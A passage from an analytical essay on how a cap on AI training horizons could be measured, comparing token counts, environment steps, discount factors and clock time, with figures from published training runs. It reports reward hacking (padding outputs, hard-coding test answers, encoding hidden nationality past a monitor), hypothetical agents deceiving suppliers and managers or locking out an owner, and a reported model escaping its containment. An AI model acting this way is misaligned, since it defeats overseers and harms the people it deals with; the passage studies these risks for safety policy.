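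Motwani and colleagues chained together school-level maths questions so that each question needed the answer to the one before, and rewarded a model only for the final answer. They measured the horizon by the number of questions in the chain. The model, which is small by current standards, answered 82.79 per cent of single questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 68.5 per cent (0.8279²) of two-question chains, but it solved only 35.06 per cent. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a chain requires skills that single questions don't, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Training on single questions raised the score on two-question chains only to 39.42 per cent, whereas training on chains that gradually lengthened to five questions raised it to 58.51 per cent.

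These results show that an outcome reward can teach a model to set subgoals, abandon an approach and use earlier results in later steps. It is fair to call this planning, but the plans are about the model's own text and a fixed problem that doesn't react to them. The model gets no practice or reward for predicting what a person will do or for getting that person to do something else.

One reason not to be entirely reassured is that the skills transfer. After training on chained school questions, Motwani and colleagues' model also did better on competition maths, other reasoning puzzles and tests with long inputs. A model that has learned to manage a long derivation may be better at managing a long project, even though nobody rewarded it for one. This is a gain in ability rather than incentive, so a horizon cap doesn't directly control it. The tests covered problem-solving, not the model's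 behaviour towards people.

The other reason a long trace is hard to classify is that it can be about anything. A developer could ask for a negotiating strategy, let the model think for 100,000 tokens and have a panel of experts grade the result. The model would practice reasoning about how people react over months, all within a single action. Its reward would depend on what the panel thinks of the strategy, not on what the other side does. This is similar to an approval reward, and it leaves the model with an incentive to impress the panel.

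### Very long single actions are hard to check

Even if a long trace is a single action, it isn't necessarily safe. In a footnote to their definition of a step, Farquhar and colleagues say they suspect that a series of steps is usually harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, because the responses in between create branches. But they add that very long or very consequential single steps are also very hard to evaluate. MONA relies on the overseer to catch reward hacks that fit inside a single step. In one of their coding tasks, for example, the model could write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want designers to shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately.

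At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, which takes five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Each R1-Zero training update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts in total. If every attempt ran to 100,000 tokens, a person would need more than 2,500 hours to read the traces from one update.

This hardly matters for a maths problem with a known answer, where the grader only has to compare two numbers, but it matters a great deal when the grader has to judge the text. *MiniMax-M1* describes using other AI models to grade tasks that had no simple check. These graders preferred longer outputs to better short ones, so the trained model could raise its score by padding, a reward hack that fits entirely inside a single action. The paper reports that fixing the graders beforehand often failed to prevent this, so the developers watched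 for it throughout training and recalibrated the graders whenever it appeared.

A limit on tokens would restrict how much unchecked text one reward can cover. That is a reasonable aim, but it differs from limiting long-range planning, and the right limit would depend on the grader. A program that verifies formal proofs can check a million tokens line by line, while a tired human reader may start missing things after a few thousand.

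### Lengths in published training runs

R1-Zero trained with a maximum output of 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 tokens for the rest, up to update 10,400. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both the score and response length jumped when the limit doubled. MiniMax-M1 started with a limit of 40,000 tokens, which rose to 48,000, 56,000, 64,000, 72,000 and finally 80,000. Its developers raised the limit when the model seemed ready, judging partly by whether the longest one per cent of outputs were getting close to it. Typical traces were shorter than these limits. MiniMax-M1's responses on AIME problems and a set of coding problems eventually averaged more than 20,000 tokens.

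Agents that use tools are harder to describe with one number. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains coding agents that can replace a full context with a summary up to three times in one attempt. It limits each response to 10,240 tokens and the context to 64,000 or 80,000, depending on the model. A whole attempt could then total roughly 200,000 tokens. A cap of 50,000 would permit this run if it applied to each response, but forbid it if it applied to the context or the whole attempt. *QUEST* (2026) describes training research agents on trajectories of more than 200,000 tokens by splitting them into shorter sessions.

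| Source | Length in training | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 32,768, later 65,536 | one output, including the reasoning |
| *MiniMax-M1* | 40,000, raised in stages to 80,000 | one output, including the reasoning |
| *Highlight-Then-Summarize* | up to 133,120 | a long document plus at most 2,048 tokens of output |
| *MEMENTO* | about 12,000 per segment, up to three segments | the model's text plus tool outputs |
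| *CompactionRL* | 10,240 per response, 64,000 or 80,000 per context | one response, and the text the model can see at once |
| *QUEST* | more than 200,000 | a whole trajectory, split into sessions |

Developers of the newest open models tend to advertise the context window, which is the most text a model can take into account at once. *DeepSeek-V4* and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page both give a million tokens. That figure limits how long a trace the model could handle, but it doesn't show how long the traces in training were. *DeepSeek-V4* says its developers trained separate models for different levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty and context window, but the table comparing these levels describes them in words rather than in tokens.

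The DeepSeek-V4 report also shows why a cap would have to cover the models used to teach the released model. The developers first trained more than ten specialist models by reinforcement learning. They then trained the final model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the final model wrote itself, which replaced the previous version's stage of mixed reinforcement learning. If a cap applied only to the reinforcement learning of the released model, a developer could train the specialists at any length and pass on what they had learned.

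The output limits set for users can also be mistaken for training lengths. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's public documentation lists a limit of 128,000 output tokens for GPT-5, and a comparison table in *MiniMax-M1* lists 100,000 tokens of extended thinking for OpenAI's o3. A trace of 100,000 tokens is therefore realistic, but neither figure shows how long the traces were in training.

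### How a token cap fails in both directions

A token cap lets through training that it ought to stop, and the simplest way to get under it is to make the model's reasoning shorter. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to cut a small model's reasoning from about 3,700 tokens per attempt to between 1,600 and 2,000, and matched the original accuracy. The token count fell by about half, though the tasks' horizon didn't have to change. A developer facing a cap would certainly try to shorten a 100,000-token trace too, but we can't assume it would shrink by the same proportion.

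A model might also do part of its reasoning without words, by passing its internal numerical states from one round of computation to the next instead of turning them into text. This reasoning would add no tokens, however long it went on. A cap that pushed developers toward it would be counterproductive, because overseers can at least read a written trace. Heavily compressed text has the same problem to a lesser degree.

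The more basic problem with counting tokens is that dangerous behaviour may need very little text. Suppose an agent negotiates with a supplier for a month and earns its reward from the final price. If it writes fifty emails of 200 tokens each, with a little reasoning before each one, it might produce 30,000 tokens. That is less than R1-Zero could write about a single maths problem. Yet over that month the agent can mislead the supplier, hide information from its own managers and gain reward from both.

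Multi-step reward hacking doesn't require many tokens either. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model wrote a short summary of a loan application, then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor failed to notice it. A token cap loose enough to allow any useful reasoning would have allowed this too.

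A token cap also forbids some training that poses little danger. Suppose a model needs 100,000 tokens to find a proof, and a proof-checking program verifies every line. The model might exploit bugs in the checker, but otherwise, as in Go, it has nobody to deceive. A cap of 50,000 tokens would still forbid this training, while allowing the month of negotiation.

How much a token limit would reduce performance depends on the model and on where the limit is set. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) trained two small models on maths. A limit of 512 tokens was enough for a maths specialist that writes compact answers, but it cut off the reasoning of a general-purpose model, whose accuracy on a standard set of maths problems fell to 5 per cent. Doubling the limit restored meaningful performance. A uniform cap would therefore most restrict models that write their reasoning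 out in full.

The loss may be smaller at much greater lengths. The version of MiniMax-M1 trained with an 80,000-token limit scored 86.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 83.3 for the 40,000-token version. On a benchmark of real software repairs, the two scored 56.0 and 55.6. The developers also gave the 80,000-token version further training on harder problems, so these differences don't measure the effect of the limit alone. The results come from one model in 2025, and harder research problems could well benefit more from long traces.

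A drafter could keep the token cap and exempt tasks that a program can check completely, such as formal proofs. The cap would still miss the emails. To catch those, the drafter would have to lower the cap until it also stopped most ordinary reasoning, or add a second rule about what happens between the model's messages.

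## Counting environment steps and reading the discount factor

If we count environment steps instead of tokens, the month-long email negotiation becomes longer than the proof. A proof that takes 100,000 tokens to find is one step, provided the model gets no response before submitting it. The negotiation is about fifty steps, one for each email. A cap of twenty steps would therefore allow the proof and stop the negotiation, whereas a cap of 50,000 tokens would do the opposite.

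Counting environment steps is an improvement, but developers have a lot of control over how many steps a task contains, and the same number of steps can cover a few seconds or several years. Developers can also limit the horizon with a discount factor, which looks like a cap but works differently.

### What ends a step

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the model gets a reward or an outside response, whether or not it then reacts. In a chat, a step is everything the model writes, including its reasoning, before the user answers. A conversation in which the model sends ten messages has ten steps.

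When a model calls a tool, the step ends once the output comes back. If the model sends five searches at once and receives all the results together, that is one step, because it couldn't use the first result to choose the second search. If it waits for each result before sending the next search, that is five steps. In chess, the opponent's reply ends the step. A video game doesn't wait for the player, so the step ends when the program next receives the state of the game and can choose again.

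Rewards can also divide a stretch of text into steps, so a developer can change the step count just by changing the grading. Suppose a model writes a piece of software and then its manual, with no response in between. Taken literally, the definition gives two steps if the developer scores them separately and one step if a single score covers both.

Farquhar and colleagues say that most environments have a natural step, such as a turn of dialogue or a single request to a web server. They don't recommend always using it, since a large step can contain a whole reward hack. They also note that choosing the step size is closely related to choosing how many steps the horizon should cover. Two ten-command steps reach about as far as twenty one-command steps, so limiting the number of steps achieves little without also limiting their size.

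In one of their experiments, a model writes tests for a program in one step and the program in the next, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. If the model submitted both together, the step count would fall from two to one, and even a one-step objective would reward the easy tests for the score they help produce.

### One script or fifty commands

Suppose a developer trains a model to move fifty customer accounts to a new computer system and rewards it at the end for the number that arrive intact. The model can type one command per account and read each result, which takes fifty steps. It can also do the same task for the same reward in one step, by writing a script that contains all fifty commands and reading one report at the end.

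The script does take something away from the model, since it can't improvise after the tenth account. But it can include instructions for what to do when a command fails, and it can even call another model to decide. The script then reacts to the intermediate results on the model's behalf, and training credits the model for how all of it turns out. (The lemonade stand's five-day plan, submitted on the first morning, worked the same way.)

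A cap on steps would encourage developers to train models to write long scripts that run many commands in one step. This would make oversight harder, because an overseer can read separate commands one at a time and stop the model between any two of them, but has only one chance to object to a long script. A rule could count every command a script runs, but the drafter would then have to define a command, since one line of code can start thousands of operations.

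Training can also combine several steps into one without anyone trying to get around a rule. Osogami describes an agent that searches for a good sequence of steps and then trains its own language model to carry out the whole sequence in a single step. The agent's step count would fall as it became more capable.

Even for chess, published game lengths can differ by a factor of two. When OpenAI (2018) announced OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, it wrote that chess games usually end before 40 moves. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the later paper about the program, gives 80. The announcement presumably counts White's move and Black's reply as one move. A program that plays one side would take about 40 steps by the MONA definition, and a program that plays both sides against itself would choose about 80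 moves.

### When eight steps is a long task

Researchers use "long-horizon" for tasks that differ in length by a factor of thousands. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. They classed a task as short if the best solution takes at most four steps, medium if five to seven, and long if more than seven. A game of Dota 2 takes OpenAI Five about 20,000 steps.

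In the household tasks, performance already fell at eight steps. A small model trained with GRPO succeeded on 76.7 per cent of short tasks, 73.9 per cent of medium ones and 53.5 per cent of long ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to GRPO giving every action in an attempt the same credit, because this penalises correct early actions for later mistakes and rewards an attempt that gets halfway no more than one that achieves nothing.

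Their own method, BEACON, divides each attempt at milestones, such as picking up the right object, and rewards progress towards each one. It raised the small model's success rate on long tasks to 92.9 per cent. With a larger model, the rate rose from 64.7 to 90.0 per cent. Much of the difficulty in this case came from how the models were trained, which weakens the hope some people have that long-horizon training will remain too difficult to need a cap.

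BEACON's milestones might seem to shorten the horizon, since the model no longer has to wait until the end for a reward. They don't, because the push on each action is

A(attempt) + λ · A(segment)

where the first term compares the final result with that of other attempts, the second compares progress within the current segment, and λ sets the balance between them. The first term is the same for every action in the attempt. An action taken before the first milestone therefore still gets credit for what happens after the last one, and the horizon in steps is as long as it was under GRPO.

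### How a discount factor weighs the future

With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives k steps after an action counts γᵏ times its face value. If a program earned one coin at every step forever, the total would be

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 steps at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its value, so the effective horizon is not a hard cutoff.

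Consider a plan that costs 1 coin a step for 100 steps and then pays 200 coins, where the alternative is to do nothing and earn nothing. Seen from the first step,

cost = 1 + γ + … + γ⁹⁹ = (1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ)

payoff = 200 · γ¹⁰⁰

At γ = 0.99 the payoff is worth about 73 coins and the cost is about 63, so training favours the plan. At γ = 0.95 the payoff is worth about 1.2 coins and the cost is about 20, so training favours doing nothing. An effective horizon of 20 steps appears to have ruled out a 100-step plan.

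If the payoff rises to 4,000 coins, it is worth about 23.7 coins at γ = 0.95. That is more than the cost, so training favours the plan again. In general, the plan pays whenever the payoff is larger than (γ⁻¹⁰⁰ − 1)/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon in steps | Payoff needed to justify the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 173 |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 3,360 |
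| 0.9 | 10 | about 376,000 |

Discounting therefore reduces the value of distant rewards but doesn't exclude them. This matters for the argument behind a cap, because an agent that gained control over its own reward could collect very large rewards. If it could secure 200 coins a step indefinitely, starting at step 100, that would be equivalent to a single payment of 4,000 coins at step 100. By contrast, the M-step objective described earlier gives an action no direct credit for rewards beyond its cut-off, however large they are.

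A developer can make discounting much stricter by limiting the reward per step. If the agent can earn at most 1 coin per step, then at γ = 0.95 all the rewards from step 100 onwards are worth at most 20 × 0.0059, or about 0.12 coins, at the start. Those rewards couldn't make up for a plan that gives up even one coin at the start. The training code would have to enforce the limit in a way the agent couldn't tamper with.

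Plans that give up little immediate reward are harder to rule out. Suppose two versions of an email do equally well today, but one makes the supplier slightly easier to manipulate in a month. Choosing that version gives up no reward today, so any γ above 0 favours it. In practice the difference may be too small to show up above the noise of training, but then the noise, rather than the discount factor, keeps the model from learning to prefer that version.

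An auditor would also have to check which rewards a discount factor applies to. Wang and colleagues set γ = 0.95 in BEACON, but it only reduces the milestone reward for actions taken long before the milestone. The term for the final result has no discount, so the effective horizon of 20 steps that γ = 0.95 would suggest doesn't apply to it. Ordinary GRPO usually has no discount either, so γ is 1 and only the end of the episode limits the horizon.

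A discount can apply per token or per environment step. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 tokens if the discount applies per token and 100 tool calls if it applies per environment step, so a rule that only named a value of γ would allow both.

### OpenAI Five in steps and minutes

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. It is old by now, but its developers published enough detail to convert between the units. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the program chose an action on every fourth frame, so

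one step = 4/30 ≈ 0.133 seconds

one game = 45 minutes = 2,700 seconds ≈ 20,000 steps

The same game would have taken 81,000 steps if the program had acted on every frame, and 2,700 if it had acted once a second. Acting less often might have made it play worse, but it wouldn't have shortened the game.

To express a discount factor in time, we can ask how long it takes for a reward to lose half its weight. This half-life h satisfies γʰ = ½, so

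h = ln 2 / (−ln γ) ≈ 0.69/(1 − γ)

OpenAI reported raising γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997. At 0.998 the half-life is about 346 steps, or 46 seconds. At 0.9997 it is about 2,310 steps, or five minutes. A change in the third decimal place made the half-life almost seven times as long, so a legal limit on γ would need to specify rounding very precisely.

A value of γ means little unless the step length is also given. For a business agent that takes one step a day, γ = 0.998 gives a half-life of 346 days instead of 46 seconds.

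Berner and colleagues report horizons in a different way. They multiply the effective horizon by the duration of a step, which at γ = 0.9997 gives

0.133/(1 − 0.9997) ≈ 444 seconds

or a little over seven minutes. A developer could therefore describe the same setting as a horizon of five minutes or of seven, depending on the convention.

Berner and colleagues took a version of the program trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with several different horizons. Longer horizons gave a higher win rate against the starting version, up to the longest they tried (six to twelve minutes), though the gains diminished towards the end of that range. Developers therefore had a good reason to raise γ, and a cap on it would have reduced performance somewhat.

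OpenAI observed that OpenAI Five would give up gold in the short term to gain control of the map, and took this as further evidence that it was optimizing over a long horizon. OpenAI also said that researchers, including its own, had generally expected long horizons to require fundamentally new methods, but existing algorithms were good enough when run at a large enough scale. Barak and Edelman's calculation about rare rewards explains that expectation, but OpenAI Five also received rewards during the game for things like collecting resources, so it didn't have to learn from the final result alone.

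An inspector could also mistake the length of each piece of training data for the horizon, which is much longer. The machines playing the games sent their data for training in pieces of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. The program could still learn to pursue rewards several minutes away, because it also trained a value function, which forecasts the rewards still to come. At the end of each piece, this forecast stands in for the rewards from the rest of the game. The table combines these figures, which come from different stages of the project.

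| What an inspector could measure | Steps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.133 seconds |
| Piece of a game sent for training | 256 | 34 seconds |
| Half-life at γ = 0.9997 | about 2,310 | about 5 minutes |
| Effective horizon at γ = 0.9997 | about 3,330 | about 7 minutes |
| Whole game | about 20,000 | about 45 minutes |

Even OpenAI Five's effective horizon is more than sixty times as long as the fifty-step email negotiation. But all of OpenAI Five's steps took place inside a game with fixed rules, mostly against copies of itself. A cap low enough to rule out training on the negotiation would also rule out OpenAI Five and training on 150-move games of Go. It would rule out a theorem-proving model that calls a proof checker 300 times while working on a proof, although that model is little more dangerous than one that submits its proof in a single step.

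### How far an agent plans and how long it runs

An agent can run for years without ever planning more than a few steps ahead. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines such an agent mathematically. At every step, the agent builds a model of the next N steps, works out which actions would earn the most reward within them, and takes the first of those actions. It then builds a new model that starts one step later, and continues this way indefinitely. No decision takes into account anything more than N steps away.

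Suppose an agent of this kind runs the lemonade stand for a 90-day summer and looks at three days at a time. Over three days, selling every day still earns more than spending one day on posters, so the agent sells every day and earns 900 coins over the summer. Spending the first day on posters would have raised the total to 1,246 coins, but the agent never does this, however long the summer lasts.

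Holtman expects this short-sightedness to help with safety in three ways. People can oversee the agent more easily, since it never starts a plan whose reward comes only after N steps. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future have no immediate consequences. And if people ever had to fight such an agent, they could exploit its failure to prepare. The agent may still carry out harmful plans that bring reward within N steps. For example, it will lock its owner out if doing so brings in more coins within three days.

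Holtman also describes a limit on running time, which stops an agent after a fixed number of steps in case the people overseeing it can no longer stop it. The agent still plans over an unlimited horizon, as if it would never stop. Its planning model leaves out the stopping mechanism so that the agent has no direct reason to interfere with it. The other agent has a short planning horizon but no limit on its running time.

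A horizon cap should limit the equivalent of N. A rule that counted how long an agent stays in operation would forbid a customer-service model that has worked for a year, even if the developer trained it only on single replies. It would also permit a model that runs for an hour, even if its training rewarded it for results months later.

The comparison with trained models is inexact because N is a number in the program of Holtman's agent, and changing it changes every later decision. A language model trained on short episodes has no such number inside it, and may still look further ahead than its training rewarded.

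### Limiting actions between human checks

Osogami would let agents take T actions in a row without a human once sequences of T − 1 have proved very low in risk. He chose to count actions because nobody can fully observe the state of an agent's world or list all the states that might lead to a catastrophe. But the developer knows which actions an agent can take and can record them as they happen.

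Osogami suggests that a regulator could count only actions with tangible effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software or interactions with people, and ignore individual tokens and internal reasoning. This seems useful for a training cap too. Under the MONA definition, opening a file and emailing a supplier are both steps, because the model gets a response to each. A count of outside effects could include only the email. When several agents work together, Osogami would count the actions across the whole network, but he admits that he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

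The main weakness is the step from T − 1 to T. If an agent has 100 possible actions, there are 10²⁰ sequences of ten actions and 10²² sequences of eleven, so evidence from the shorter sequences covers a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes of the longer ones. A harmful plan that needs eleven actions can't appear in tests that stop at ten. Osogami concedes that length is "not a direct proxy for risk" and argues only that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length.

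The evidence may also mislead, for the same reason Cohen rejected testing. Osogami himself shares that worry and adds that an agent could act harmlessly until a date when it is already in use.

Developers would define both the list of permitted actions and the way to count them. Osogami sees this as an advantage because it forces developers to think through what the agent is allowed to do, and an agent whose list is too open-ended wouldn't be ready for deployment. But it also lets a developer put "run a script" on the list and count it as one action. The regulator would have to reject actions that large, which brings back the problem of step size.

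His limit is still useful as a rule for deployment, since it guarantees that a person can look at the agent's work at regular intervals. But it can't simply be moved to training, because an agent that reaches T actions may consult a human and continue under supervision. Suppose a developer trains a model on tasks of 100 actions, with a human check after every ten and a single reward at the end. The model never takes more than ten actions without supervision, but its first action still gets credit for a result 100 actions later. The model also has an incentive to pass every check, including by misleading the people who carry them out.

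## Measuring clock time

A limit in hours or days looks harder to get around than a limit on steps. A developer can use a script to run fifty commands in one step, but can't make a real supplier answer a month's worth of emails in an afternoon. Training logs also normally carry timestamps, so an auditor can check the limit. But an episode's length can mean at least four different things, and for the same training they can differ by a factor of thousands.

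### Four clocks

The month-long negotiation, with its fifty emails and 30,000 tokens, has a different length under each of three measures of time. Generation time is the time the model spends producing text, which at 60 tokens a second is 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. Elapsed time runs from the model's first action to the reward, including every wait for a reply, so it is a month. Human working time is the time a skilled person would need for the same job, which at twelve minutes an email is ten hours.

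The fourth clock is simulated time, which is the time that passes on the calendar inside a simulation. It applies when the developer replaces the supplier with a program that plays the part. If the program answers each email within 15 seconds and the calendar then jumps ahead, a simulated month takes about 21 minutes of elapsed time.

| Clock | Real supplier | Simulated supplier | What a cap on it would limit |
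|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | the amount of text, depending on the hardware |
| Elapsed time | a month | 21 minutes | the real events that can affect the reward |
| Simulated time | none | a month | the period the simulation claims to cover |
| Human working time | 10 hours | 10 hours | the amount of work in the task |

A rule of "no episodes longer than a day" would forbid or allow the training in the second column, depending on which clock the drafter meant.

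### Generation time changes with the hardware

A reasoning trace of 100,000 tokens takes about 28 minutes on hardware that generates 60 tokens a second and under 3 minutes on hardware that generates 600. A ten-minute cap on generation time would therefore forbid the trace on the slower hardware and allow it on the faster. The training incentive is the same at either speed, because the first token gets credit for the same answer at the end of the trace.

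In ten minutes, a model can generate 36,000 tokens at the lower speed and 360,000 at the higher one, so switching to faster chips would allow ten times as many tokens under the same limit. Speed also varies on the same chips, since running more attempts at once usually slows each of them down. For a similar reason, METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, doesn't report how long agents take in its tests. It explains on its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that this "varies greatly by inference provider and exact agent setup".

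A cap on generation time is therefore a token cap whose limit changes with the hardware. It would also allow the negotiation, which takes eight minutes of generation time.

### A simulated year in nineteen minutes

In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), language models run a simulated startup for one year, starting with $200,000. The model accepts contracts and assigns employees to them. When it has nothing more to do, it issues a command that moves the calendar to the next event, such as a payday or a contract reaching its halfway point. The simulated year took GPT-5.4 an average of 19 minutes, about 28,000 times faster than real time. Gemini 3 Flash needed 6 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 needed 70. Opus processed about 4.4 times as many tokens as Flash but took nearly twelve times as long, so token count alone doesn't explain the difference.

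He and colleagues used these runs to test models and didn't train any on them. But a developer easily could, because anything a program can grade automatically can serve as a reinforcement learning environment (METR, 2026). The test also seems well suited to teaching long-range planning. A company that works repeatedly for the same client builds up trust, which can halve the work that later contracts require. Some clients offer attractive fees and then inflate the work until the deadline is almost impossible to meet, and the model has to recognize them from its own failures. If a developer based the reward on the money in the bank at the end of the year, training would credit the choice of a client in January with income in December. A one-hour cap on elapsed time would allow this training for GPT-5.4 and forbid it for Opus 4.6, although the reward would be the same.

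Simulated time does better here because it counts the year. However, the simulation's designer decides how much happens in a year. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a simulated lending company moves forward a month at a time, so 132 updates cover eleven years. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates one year of business, the longest run took 3,599 turns. If the designer of the lemonade stand relabelled its five days as five years, the program would face the same choices for the same coins, but its training would count as hundreds of times longer under a cap on simulated time.

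The model may also control the simulated calendar. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to run for up to 2,000 messages. Each tool use moved the calendar forward by five minutes to five hours, and a separate command skipped to the next day. Most runs took five to ten real hours. One model, o3-mini, reached day 222, but for some periods it did nothing except wait for the next day. A person who played for five hours got through only 67 days and still ended with nearly as much money as o3-mini averaged. So more simulated days don't necessarily mean more planning, even within one simulation.

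Simulated time can matter even though no real person gets hurt, because a cap is meant to control what training strengthens. If a simulated owner can close the lemonade stand and the program earns more by locking her out, training rewards locking her out, just as it would if she were real. A cap that counts only real time would not cover this case. Counting simulated time would cover it, but would also cover simulations of glaciers and planetary orbits, where long periods pass and nobody reacts to the model.

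### The time a person would need

The best-known durations in discussions of AI progress measure human working time. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. In January 2026 METR cited a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

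METR describes the time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, so Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean that it can work alone for that long or that its developer trained it on five-hour attempts. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. The same method gives values 40 to 100 times lower for work that requires looking at a screen, although the model's training is the same in both measurements.

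A limit on the time horizon would limit a model's ability. It would restrict a model that became very good at programming by training on ten-minute exercises, but allow a poor negotiator trained on year-long results. Some people may want to limit ability for other reasons, but that wouldn't cap the training horizon.

A drafter could instead apply human working time to the training tasks, for example by forbidding tasks that would take a skilled person more than eight hours. Faster chips wouldn't change this number, but the limit would still forbid a proof that takes a mathematician a week, even if the model finds it in a single action and has nobody to influence. The auditor would also need someone to time the work, which METR's experience suggests is expensive and imprecise. The human times for most of its longer tasks are estimated rather than measured, and different reasonable conventions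 can change the results by more than a quarter.

METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which fits the earlier point that a cap should count parallel attempts separately.

### Elapsed time and Carlsmith's ceiling

Elapsed time is the only one of the four clocks that gives a guarantee, because no update can respond to effects that haven't happened yet. This is the basis of Carlsmith's six-month limit for training that runs from 1 January to 1 July. For most actions the bound is even tighter. If the last update happens at time T, an action at time t satisfies

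time over which its effects can count ≤ T − t

An action on 1 June can get credit for at most 30 days of effects. If the model's actions are spread evenly over the six months, the average bound is three months. An auditor can apply the bound without understanding the training algorithm or trusting the developer's definition of an episode. The bound holds even if incentives carry over unnoticed from one attempt to the next.

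A limit on clock time needs a carefully chosen starting date. Carlsmith's example assumes that the model takes all its actions during training. But a developer could train on records of advice that an earlier version gave users two years ago, and score the advice by what happened to those users. A training run that lasts one day could then respond to two years of effects. The clock should therefore start at the earliest recorded action used in training, including in any earlier runs that produced the starting model.

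The true figure is usually far below this upper bound. For six months of ten-minute tasks, the bound is about 26,000 times the true figure. A developer could hardly use six-month attempts in a six-month training run, because the model would finish its first attempts just as training ended and learn almost nothing from them. With month-long attempts, there is time for about six rounds of trying something and learning from the result. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates. If each had required a new set of twelve-hour attempts, training would have taken more than 14 years.

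Developers reduce this problem by letting attempts overlap with updates. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report on a family of models trained on Chinese chips, describes a system that pauses a long attempt while the developer installs the updated model, then resumes it under that model, so a single task can span several updates. This makes long attempts more practical, but the measured clock time then includes pauses when the model is doing nothing.

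Whether such a pause matters depends on whether the environment changes during it. If the model is repairing software on an isolated computer, the environment can stay the same while the model waits overnight for hardware, and the wait then adds nothing to what the model could gain by planning ahead. If the model has just emailed a supplier, the supplier may talk to a competitor overnight. A rule could subtract pauses during which the environment doesn't change, provided the developer can prove that it didn't. Grading delays raise a similar question, since a score held in a queue for two days may not depend on anything that happened during that time.

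A cap on a single attempt would use the same clock with a much lower limit. With a one-day cap, no reward could depend on what a real supplier does next week. That limit is useful because people and institutions are slow, and a developer can't speed them up by buying chips. But a model can do a lot with software in a day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model took an hour to find a weakness in the closed-off environment meant to contain it, then used the weakness to post its results on a public website.

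The cap would have to apply to the longest attempts, not an average. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that attempts vary greatly in length and that a few last far longer than the rest. If 99 attempts take ten minutes each and one takes two days, the median is ten minutes and the mean is about 39 minutes, so an auditor who saw only those figures would miss the two-day attempt.

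### What developers have published

Some researchers already limit elapsed time in training, though they do so to make training feasible. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. A full attempt can take more than twelve hours, which they considered infeasible for reinforcement learning, so they stopped each attempt at a time limit (two hours, in their example) and had another model grade the code the agent had produced by then. They raised the limit in stages. This part of the training increased the agent's average score on a test of such tasks from 55.92 to 62.59, which gives developers a reason to keep raising the limit. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer attempts from that of more training.

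Two OpenAI posts give much longer times, but neither gives the length of a training attempt. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) says that OpenAI saw this coding model work on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The July 2026 post says that the actions of long-running models may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks".

| Source | Published duration | What it describes |
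|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 hours as an example, raised in stages | training |
| Backlund and Petersson | 5 to 10 hours for most runs | evaluation |
| OpenAI, on GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max | more than 24 hours | internal evaluation; training length not given |
| OpenAI, on long-running models | hours, days or weeks | use; training length not given |

The length of deployed runs doesn't show how long training attempts were. GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max learned in training to continue a task by compaction, which replaces a full context with a summary. In use, it repeats this until it finishes the task. OpenAI could have trained it on attempts with two or three summaries, and it could still have continued through fifty in use. The July post says that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions in long attempts, and that training for this skill kept the model's behaviour acceptable for longer.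 That suggests some of the training involved long attempts, but they could have lasted hours or weeks. The safety researcher Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that reinforcement learning might extend to "a week or a month at most", but this was an estimate, not a measurement.

A time limit doesn't show how long runs actually last. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), which tests whether agents can build computer models of living tissue, each run could last four hours. The median run took 70 minutes for GPT‑6.1 Sol and 44 minutes for the smaller GPT‑6 Luna, and only 4 of their 600 runs reached the limit. To find out how long training attempts last, an auditor would need each attempt's start and end times.

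## Measuring how far rewarded consequences reach

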